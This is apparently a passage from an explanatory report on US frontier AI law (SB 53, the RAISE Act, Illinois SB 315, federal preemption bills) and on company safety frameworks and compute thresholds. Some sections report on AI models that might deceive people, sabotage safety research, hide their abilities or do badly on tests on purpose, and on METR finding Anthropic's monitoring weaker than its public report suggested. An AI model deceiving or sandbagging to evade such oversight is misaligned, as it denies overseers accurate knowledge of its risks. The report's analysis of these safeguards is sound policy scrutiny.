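The incident rules also became weaker. Until that day, the bill had required companies to report the theft of model weights even if no one was hurt, as San Francisco Public Press' *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* points out.

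These cuts made it harder to oppose the bill. *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, published in Transformer, said OpenAI's complaints about stifling innovation looked even weaker without the audits. Anthropic supported SB 53, and Amodei liked that it distinguished between large and small companies.

The loss of the audits matters, even though the requirement would have been delayed, because the attorney general has no routine way to check whether a company is following its own framework, as SB 53 requires. The office must rely on what the company publishes and reports, and on what employees choose to disclose. The argument that auditors needed until 2030 also looks dated, since six leading companies have promised the White House that they will engage an auditor by the end of December 2026.

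### The two measures compared

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (in force 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs, plus some fine-tuned models | Above 10^26 operations |
| Company size | No separate test | Main duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety framework | Had to meet a duty of reasonable care | Has to exist, be public and match what the company does |
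| Dangerous model | No release or internal use if the risk was unreasonable | No ban, unless the company's framework contains one |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to do it | No duty |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency |
| Computing providers | Had to check large customers | No duties |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Employees who manage the most severe risks |
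| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
| Updating the compute threshold | State agency, every year | Legislature, on advice |

### What California gave up, and what it got

The most important thing SB 53 dropped was any safety standard that companies don't choose for themselves. Under SB 1047, a court could have found a developer careless even if it had followed its own protocol perfectly. A company can generally meet SB 53's main demand by publishing a weak framework and following it. Because detailed promises are easier to break than vague ones, the law exposes careful companies to more legal risk than careless ones.

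The penalties alone probably won't change this. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, whereas the EU can fine a company 3% of its turnover. A developer in a close race could treat California's fine as a small cost of releasing early, though a public lawsuit might hurt it more.

SB 53 is the first US state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in *California's SB 53*. It requires companies to keep a framework and follow it, whereas previously they could drop their Seoul commitments without violating any such requirement. SB 53 is also stricter than SB 1047 in one respect, because the attorney general can seek a penalty for a missing or misleading document even if no one has been harmed or put in imminent danger. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, and New York and Illinois have since gone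 further in some respects.

The 10^26 threshold is now the law's most obvious weakness. If Anthropic's figures include all the training that the statute counts, the company can release most of its 2026 models without the reports that SB 53 requires for a frontier model. It still has to maintain a framework if it has trained even one model above the threshold.

Outsiders will find it hard to tell how well the reporting duties work, because incident and whistleblower reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state must publish anonymised summaries of both every year from 2027. The Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition of a frontier model. It can propose a lower threshold or a different measure, but only the legislature can adopt either.

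## Did other states follow California, and could Washington stop them?

New York and Illinois both passed frontier AI laws modelled on SB 53, each with its own additions. Over the same period, President Trump and his allies in Congress tried to stop states from regulating AI. By early December 2026 they had not displaced any of the three states' frontier laws, and Congress had still not passed a federal statute on frontier models.

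### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California's passed SB 53. At that stage the bill looked more like SB 1047. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also barred developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

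Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislative leaders had agreed to amend it in the new year. New York governors often bargain this way because they can't change a bill themselves. National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) told companies to prepare for the agreed version rather than the one Hochul had signed. Hochul objected in a memorandum that the original would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

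The amendments to New York's RAISE Act dropped the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. They also replaced the training-cost threshold with California's test of $500 million in annual revenue and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California had scaled back its rules in much the same way, but over a year and two separate bills, SB 1047 and SB 53.

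The final law still goes further than SB 53 in a few ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Large developers have to keep the state informed about who owns them. The most promising addition is a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the agency that regulates New York's banks and insurers. The office can write detailed rules under the Act, as the law firm Wiley explains in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), so without new legislation it could supply the specificity that Hochul found missing.

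It is uncertain how much the office can do. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) doubts, for both practical and constitutional reasons, that a New York financial regulator could supervise Californian software companies as rigorously as a federal agency could.

### Illinois and the first audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. It is the first US law to require frontier developers to undergo independent audits (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Daily Herald reported that Pritzker said Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation" but had been unwilling to do so.

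From 1 January 2028, Illinois's law will require a developer with more than $500 million in revenue to hire an outside auditor every year to check its compliance. Most of the law's other duties start a year earlier, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California's legislature had cut a similar clause from SB 53. If the six companies in the White House accord hire their auditors on schedule, they will have a year's experience with audits before the Illinois requirement applies.

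Illinois also strengthened developers' duties to handle reports from whistleblowers and barred its own cities and counties from regulating AI, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). State lawmakers who didn't want Washington to override their AI laws were willing to override local ones because, like supporters of federal preemption, they wanted a single set of rules.

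Under the audit clause, as in financial auditing, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor who causes trouble may lose the work to one who doesn't. Illinois requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few such standards exist for frontier AI, and the Act doesn't expressly let any state agency write them. Bullock considers the clause well designed for a state law but expects auditors to compete on how little trouble they cause, deterred only by the chance of a later lawsuit.

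| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year |
| Agency with broad power to write rules | None | Office in the financial services department | None |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

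The three laws share most of their definitions and core duties, so a company can comply with all three by following their strictest provisions. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) says the laws appear to be deliberately coordinated, and predicts that many developers will follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

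All three also keep the threshold of 10^26 operations, despite its weaknesses.

### How federal law can displace state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can say in a statute that it overrides state law, and courts then decide how far that clause reaches. Without such a clause, a court may still find that the state law is overridden because nobody could obey both laws at once, or because Congress meant to regulate the whole subject itself. Two Supreme Court cases about California's pork rules show why it matters whether Congress has acted. In 2012 the Court struck down the state's ban on selling meat from pigs that couldn't walk, because Congress had reserved the regulation of slaughterhouses to the federal government. In 2023 it rejected the pork industry's challenge to a California law on how farmers house pigs. No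 federal statute conflicted with that law, so the industry had to argue that California was unconstitutionally burdening trade with other states.

The state frontier laws are closer to the second case. The federal government could reliably displace them only if Congress passed a law.

### The ten-year moratorium

Congress came closest to blocking state AI laws in the summer of 2025. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on them into that year's main budget bill, which the House passed in May. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing most laws that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, including laws on chatbots for children and hiring software as well as frontier models. It included no federal rules to replace them.

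Supporters in the Senate tried to save the proposal by shortening it to five years, but the compromise collapsed. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill. Roll Call's *Ted Cruz looks to advance Trump AI strategy with new framework* (2025) reports that the provision was unpopular in both parties, but the vote overstates the opposition. Senator Ted Cruz, who had led the push for the moratorium, voted to remove it once he had clearly lost.

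The push to preempt state AI laws resumed within months. In November 2025 Trump called for "one Federal Standard" in place of 50 state regimes. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republican leaders were looking for a way to attach preemption to other legislation. They hoped to use the annual defence bill, but Congress passed it without preemption.

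### What the December 2025 order could do

Trump then acted alone. Executive Order 14365, which he signed on 11 December 2025, told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It had several parts:

- The attorney general was to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to sue states over their AI laws.
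- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of state laws it considered too burdensome.
- States with such laws could lose some federal money, including leftover funds from a $42 billion programme to expand broadband.
- The federal communications and trade regulators were to consider whether their existing powers could displace some state rules.

An executive order can't repeal a state law or excuse a company from obeying one. The Justice Department can ask a judge to strike down a state law, but it needs a legal ground beyond the president's disagreement. Without a federal AI statute, it would probably have to argue that the state was regulating interstate commerce or violating free speech. The first argument has been harder to win since the Supreme Court's 2023 decision in National Pork Producers Council v. Ross. SB 53 is also hard to portray as protectionism because it treats in-state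 and out-of-state developers alike.

The funding threat has limits too. Congress decides what federal grants are for, and an agency can add only the conditions that the law behind the grant allows. But a state that expects to win in court might hesitate to risk its broadband money while the case is pending.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group that has contested each federal move since the order, contends that no president or agency can erase state AI laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026). EPIC is right about the president acting alone but slightly overstates the case about agencies, because a federal regulation can override state law when Congress has given the agency power over the subject. No agency clearly has that power over frontier models.

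Courts have said little so far about how this applies to frontier AI. No reported ruling has struck down any of the three frontier laws, two of which are not yet in force. The main legal fight has been over Colorado's original AI law, as Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* explains. That law dealt with discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring, so even a clear ruling on it would have settled little about SB 53. Colorado has since replaced it with a law that is less demanding for businesses.

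### Pressure on friendly states

The administration also pressured Republican allies in states such as Florida and Utah. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* lists this tactic alongside the order and the attempts at federal legislation. The GW Regulatory Studies Center credits the December order with helping to roll back or narrow legislation in several states, including Colorado and Utah. The order's contribution is hard to measure. Colorado's lawmakers, for example, had already postponed their law in the summer of 2025, months before Trump signed the order.

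This pressure was least effective in the states that mattered most for frontier policy. Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, California kept SB 53, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following summer. Democrats govern all three states and had little reason to help Trump. The campaign may therefore have discouraged frontier laws in Republican states without changing the laws that already covered the main developers.

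### The March 2026 framework

On 20 March 2026 the White House set out a framework for Congress. Manatt's *Major Federal AI Developments Signal a Rapidly Shifting Regulatory Landscape* lists its seven priorities as protecting children, strengthening communities, respecting intellectual property, preventing censorship, enabling innovation, training workers, and "Preempting Cumbersome State AI Laws". Like the order, the framework could not displace any state law by itself.

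None of the seven headings was about catastrophic risk from frontier models. The omission soon looked odd, because Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos the next month, and by June Trump had signed an order on testing frontier models.

Jung concluded in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026) that preemption would require a deal between the parties. Republicans had by then tried the budget bill, the defence bill and an executive order without reaching one.

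### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, offered such a deal on 4 June 2026. Obernolte had supported the moratorium and had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. Trahan wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to join him. Their Great American AI Act was a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill.

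The draft would have turned much of SB 53 into federal law. Large developers would have had to publish a safety framework, report on new models and disclose critical incidents. It also had three features that no state had combined:

1. **Licensed auditors.** Within a year of the law's enactment, and every six months after that, a large developer would have had to retain an independent verification organisation. The auditor would have judged whether the company's precautions were adequate, as well as whether it was complying with the law.
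2. **A federal regulator.** CAISI would have left NIST and received $100 million a year, about ten times what Congress had been giving it. It would have licensed the auditors, revoked licences and written rules on conflicts of interest.
3. **Minimum standards.** The Commerce Department could have set the "minimum quality" of the documents that developers publish. SB 53 lets a developer comply with a vague framework, and this power would have closed that gap.

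In exchange, states would have lost, for three years, the power to make or enforce any law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model. In *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 most. States would have kept their general laws and their rules on how people use AI after its release.

The line between development and use is hard to draw. If a state bars chatbots from discussing suicide methods with children, the law regulates a product on sale, but a company may be able to comply only by changing how it trains the model. Bullock thinks courts would look at what a state law does in practice, regardless of whether the state calls it a rule about use. The 2012 pork case supports this reading, because the Supreme Court treated part of a California law as an order to slaughterhouses even though the state had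 presented it as a ban on selling meat.

On that reading, the draft would also have displaced Texas's ban on developing AI with intent to produce child sexual abuse material, a California law on disclosing training data, and Colorado's replacement law. Laws like these have strong political support, and the draft contained no child safety rules to replace them.

### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors responded to much of this criticism on 23 July, when they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). The bill, from three Republicans and three Democrats, kept the frontier part of the draft and narrowed its preemption clause. PRIA's *FRONTIER Act*, a summary by a website that explains bills to the public, lists three subjects on which states could no longer create duties for developers: openness about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. States could still protect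 children, regulate people who use AI, enforce general laws, and set conditions for the AI they buy.

The FRONTIER Act would presumably override the core duties of the three state frontier laws, since its sponsors want "a uniform national standard" on those subjects (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But it would replace each type of duty it removed with a federal one.

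The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after about 45 days, and a final one would last up to 90 days but could be renewed. Courts would have to hear cases quickly. Ignoring an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

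The FRONTIER Act would give a politician a large power, but the government has already done something similar without it. In June 2026 officials used export controls to make Anthropic switch off two models. Under the Act, they would at least have had to find an imminent catastrophic risk, observe a time limit and defend the decision in court under a law written for the purpose. The power would also cover models still in development, which the EU's powers may not.

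Audit requirements would depend on a company's size. A large developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would need an audit every year. A developer with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also be examined by a licensed auditor at least every six months. It would have 14 days to respond to the auditor's findings, and the auditor would then have 7 days to give an opinion on the response. Officials would therefore know when a developer had rejected an auditor's advice, but the public would know less because the reports to the regulator would be exempt from freedom of information requests.

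The bill keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations. *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (Restrepo, 2026) describes the thresholds as adjustable by rule, but PRIA mentions only a power to raise them. A regulator who could only raise the compute threshold could not extend the bill to efficient models that already fall below it.

According to Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing research institute, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date, citing its narrower preemption and its audits. The House referred the bill to two committees the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026) but has not passed it.

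### A ban and a federal floor

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Most other proposals in Congress would let companies keep building more capable models but try to make them do it carefully.

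A ban like this depends heavily on its definitions. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the bill would criminalise AI that already exists. By then Casar was calling a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. That ban would be easier to defend as a response to a specific danger. But AI already writes most of the leading companies' code, and officials would still have to decide how much of a developer's research its models may do.

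A third group, made up of Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, published an outline of a SAFE AI Act on 19 November. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, and would create civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), because states could still adopt stronger protections. Maloy's support shows that not all Republicans share the president's view of state laws.

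| Proposal | Main mechanism | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Federal safety duties and licensed auditors, with a three-year freeze on state laws about model development | Discussion draft of June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | The same kind of duties plus emergency orders, with preemption on three subjects | Introduced in July; in committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Ban on superintelligence and its precursors, with a pause on advanced development | Introduced in September; not passed |
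| SAFE AI Act | Federal safety duties and emergency orders, with states free to go further | Outline of November 2026 |

### The case for one national rule

Supporters of preemption usually argue that companies can't follow 50 different sets of rules. This argument has some force for AI in general, since states enacted almost 150 AI laws in 2025 alone. It is weaker for frontier safety, where only three states have comprehensive laws and those laws are nearly the same. The main duties also fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, which can afford to comply with all three laws.

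Capacity is a better argument. Bullock expects that if AI becomes as dangerous as many experts fear, governments will need to intervene heavily, and only the federal government has the staff, money and constitutional authority to do it. Expertise takes years to build, and a federal law would start that work now, whereas Illinois has to rely on auditors whom no agency licenses. National security supports the same conclusion, because a state attorney general can fine a developer whose model weights were stolen but can't do much about the foreign intelligence service that stole them.

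Neither argument requires Congress to stop the states from acting. Federal law often sets a minimum and lets states go further, as the SAFE AI Act would. Preemption was in the draft mainly because Obernolte and his party wanted it, and a bill that offered them nothing would have had little chance in a Republican Congress.

### The case against a freeze

Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake". In a statement quoted by Roll Call (2026), he argued that the draft would turn the current floor on state AI legislation "into a federal ceiling". He said states had served as a backstop for two decades while Congress stalled on technology.

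Three years is also a long time in AI policy. In June 2023, three years before the draft came out, the leading companies had not yet made even their voluntary commitments to the White House. Every rule described so far, apart from early drafts of the EU's AI Act, came later. A three-year freeze starting in 2026 would have kept the states from responding to new models until 2029.

Bullock combines the two cases, arguing that the Great American AI Act had "by far the best federal framework for frontier AI safety" of any proposal published by then, but would have done more harm than good as written. The harm would have come mainly from blocking stronger laws that states might pass as the danger becomes harder to deny, rather than from losing the three existing laws. Since states have found it much easier than Congress to legislate on AI, the act could have left the country stuck with the rules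 of 2026. Bullock also found that the framework protected only whistleblowers who reported violations of federal law, and didn't clearly require developers to act when an auditor found their precautions inadequate.

Still, Bullock didn't want Congress to give up. Without a statute, officials would keep handling dangerous models case by case, as they had with Anthropic in June. Bullock thought it would be "a very reasonable compromise" for Congress to displace state laws on catastrophic risk only where it supplied matching federal ones. The FRONTIER Act proposed something close to this later in July. The narrower bill answers the objection about child safety laws well, but it only partly answers the one about future laws, because a state that wanted stricter audits would still have to persuade Congress.

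### After the November elections

Democrats won control of both the House and the Senate on 3 November 2026, taking at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House seats from Republicans (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress takes office in January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the superintelligence ban would have to reintroduce them.

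Trahan (2026) argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that voters backed AI guardrails and that Democrats can't wait until 2028 to deliver them. Hashim (2026) is more cautious about the mandate in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, writing that AI does not seem to have decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but that strong AI legislation now looks much more likely.

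Democrats are preparing several AI bills, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Trahan plans to pursue independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability for companies whose AI causes harm. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, has made electricity costs from data centres one of his priorities. Committee chairs will also be able to summon executives, and Casar wants executives to testify under oath. Summoning them requires no new law or presidential signature, so developers will probably notice this change first.

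Passing a statute will be much harder, because Trump can veto it and has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. In Hashim's early count, Democrats would end up with perhaps 56 senators and as many as 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, or 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes. Even on that generous count, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them.

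A deal with Trump may therefore be easier than an override, and preemption is the obvious thing to offer him. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) sees the threat of a veto as a chance to pass light rules that both sides can accept. But Democrats who control Congress have less reason to give up state laws than Trahan had in June, when her party was in the minority. They may prefer to leave the states alone and wait for a different president.

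Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, told Reuters that the probability of legislation was "much higher than people anticipate". Mills said an AI crisis could build enough support to overcome the president's opposition, or Democrats could insert AI rules into one of the bills that Congress has to pass every year. Republicans had tried to insert preemption into such a bill in November 2025.

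## Have the rules changed what AI companies do?

While Congress debated, frontier developers came under binding rules in the EU in August 2025 and in California in January 2026. They now publish far more about severe risks than they did in 2023. It is hard to show that the rules caused this change, because the leading companies wrote safety frameworks before any law required one, and some of the largest changes in their conduct since then followed security failures.

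### Frameworks and grades

The 20 companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. By March, METR counted twelve companies with published frameworks, all of them signatories. Several had finished theirs in the last days before the summit, and xAI had only a draft. Mistral and the three Chinese signatories were among the eight without a published framework.

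A company can publish a framework and still manage its risks badly, so three organisations graded the companies. CSIS summarises their results from 2025.

| Grading | What it examines | Result | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index, Future of Life Institute | Public documents and companies' answers to a survey | Three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangers such as bioterrorism | Tests that a company ran and kept private |
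| SaferAI's ratings | How well published frameworks would manage risk | "Weak to very weak" for every company; the best scored 34% | Whether staff follow the framework |
| Seoul Commitment Tracker, Midas Project | Whether signatories kept the Seoul commitments | B− for Anthropic, C or worse for other leading developers | Compliance that leaves no public trace |

The Future of Life Institute concluded that "the industry is fundamentally unprepared for its own stated goals", chiefly the goal of building AI as capable as people. The marks are low partly because the organisations set demanding standards. SaferAI, for instance, takes its criteria from industries that have managed dangerous technology for decades. The three organisations also read many of the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three separate inspections would be. All these results predate SB 53, so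 they reflect how companies behaved under voluntary commitments.

### The first complaint under SB 53

Most of what companies now file is confidential. The public gets at most a summary of what signatories of the EU's Code send to the AI Office, and California keeps incident reports private. But California requires companies to publish their frameworks, so outsiders can check fairly well whether a release matched the company's framework.

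The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the Seoul tracker, ran such a check within weeks of SB 53 taking effect. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires special safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

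OpenAI replied that it had complied. It called its wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work alone for long periods. It had set out this reading in the model's safety report. Its tests and internal experts had found no such autonomy, though the company admitted that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and relied on proxies.

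Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the campaign group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. The Midas Project added that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that even if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. That argument is hard to rebut because SB 53 would have allowed OpenAI to narrow the rule openly and then release the model.

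The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. A watchdog's complaint doesn't oblige the office to sue, and unless it does, no court will decide whose reading was right. The law did raise the stakes, because in February OpenAI had to defend its compliance with a statute, whereas a year earlier it would have been accused of breaking its word.

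### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has accepted closer scrutiny than California requires. It publishes risk reports and has let METR review parts of them. The August 2026 report is 186 pages long and covers February to July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the catastrophic risk from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes.

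Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this rating on several arguments. The company's models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities. Given how the company trained and tested them, they are also unlikely to be severely misaligned without anyone having noticed. If a model did turn out to be misaligned, monitoring and barriers around its work would probably limit the harm.

METR published its assessment of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), on 20 October. The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods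 would detect a higher risk. This verdict is more worrying than "low" suggests, because the reassurance from limited capability is likely to weaken with each new model.

The reviewers had read Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples missing from the public version. Those examples made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A careful outsider would therefore have trusted one of the main safeguards too much.

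Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

In November, METR reviewed another part of the same report, this time with extensive access to private data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In its public report, Anthropic had put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just below two and Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be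 higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

The public statement was literally consistent with the private estimate, so a ban on misleading statements like the one in SB 53 might not have caught it. Readers would still have learned more from "about two". According to METR, Anthropic said it heavily redacted METR's evidence on the speed-up to keep confidential information from helping rival developers. That is a respectable reason, particularly for a company calling for a slower race, but the redactions leave the public unable to check the conclusion.

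In an earlier review, METR (2026) had similarly agreed with Anthropic's February report that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low, but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and, in summarizing it, had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any key field of research.

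Some critics doubt that METR can hold a developer to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, too many social ties to the people it assesses, and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses the social ties and the office space it shares with some AI company employees. On 15 October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team and gave up any veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. The new terms address the complaint about access, but Anthropic can still end the arrangement.

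In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR thinks companies' safety claims are still too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, a problem that better access alone won't solve. Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can. Rival companies could then copy methods that work, outside scientists could form their own views, and everyone could tell demanding evaluators from lenient ones. If Cotra is right, the auditors whom companies have promised to hire under the September 2026 White House accord will at first find few claims specific enough to audit.

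### Which laws would cover this model?

A law can change a company's behaviour only if it applies to that company. Suppose a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue trains a new general-purpose model with 6 × 10^25 FLOP and sells it in California and the EU.

| Rule | Does it cover the model? | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked) | No; the threshold was 10^26 | Training mainly on biological sequences, where the threshold was 10^23 |
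| SB 1047 (vetoed) | No; it required 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in computing | Making the model by fine-tuning one that was already covered |
| SB 53 | No; the threshold is 10^26 | Later training that takes the total above 10^26 |
| RAISE Act (from 2027) | No; the threshold is 10^26 | The same |
| EU AI Act | Yes; the threshold is 10^25 | The Commission accepting that the model poses no systemic risk |

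The model's compute is only 60% of the threshold in California's law but six times the EU's threshold. The EU would apply its full set of duties for frontier models regardless of the company's revenue.

Under SB 53, a model can become covered after its first training run, because the statute adds the compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the total. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Developers now use it heavily to improve coding and reasoning. If the company used another 5 × 10^25 FLOP on this training, the total would reach 1.1 × 10^26 and SB 53 would cover the model. A company that reports only its initial run could make a covered model look exempt.

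The company's duties under SB 53 also depend on its other models. If it had once trained a different model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, it would count as a large frontier developer and would have to keep a public framework, follow it, and give staff an anonymous channel for warnings. It still wouldn't have to publish SB 53's report on the smaller model, even if that model was the more dangerous one. A competitor that had never trained anything above 10^26 FLOP could release a model identical to the smaller one and have no duties under SB 53.

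SB 1047 would have let a state agency lower the compute threshold from 2027, but that might not have been enough here because the bill also set a separate minimum cost of $100 million. If the company rented Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour and ran them at 40% of their top speed, 6 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $84 million.

### Thresholds that fail in both directions

The example is typical of current frontier models, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models are also below California's threshold. CSIS uses estimates from outside the companies, which put three models above that threshold in May 2026 and about eighteen above the EU's. Kaplan reports that public estimates for Claude have typically been too high, so regulators depend on developers' figures to know which models a compute threshold covers.

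A few years ago, researchers mostly worried that compute thresholds would cover too many models. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26. Epoch AI concluded that regulators would have to deal with many models or keep raising the threshold.

A fixed compute threshold can both cover more ordinary models as chips get cheaper and miss some of the best models as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^26 FLOP to reach today would take about 1.7 × 10^25 in one year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two. The two-year figure is below even the EU's threshold.

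Raising or lowering the threshold can fix only one of these errors at a time. A threshold that moves with the largest training run would cover a steadier number of models. Kumar and Manning expected a rule covering models trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute to apply to 14 to 16 models a year. It would still miss an unusually efficient model.

Measures of ability would account for efficiency directly. Ho and colleagues combine many benchmarks into a single scale that makes no assumption about training compute. But a developer can't know a model's score until after training, and could train the model to do badly on the tests. Pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, is available earlier. Kaplan warns that it doesn't reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning, so a limit based on loss alone would miss much of the recent progress.

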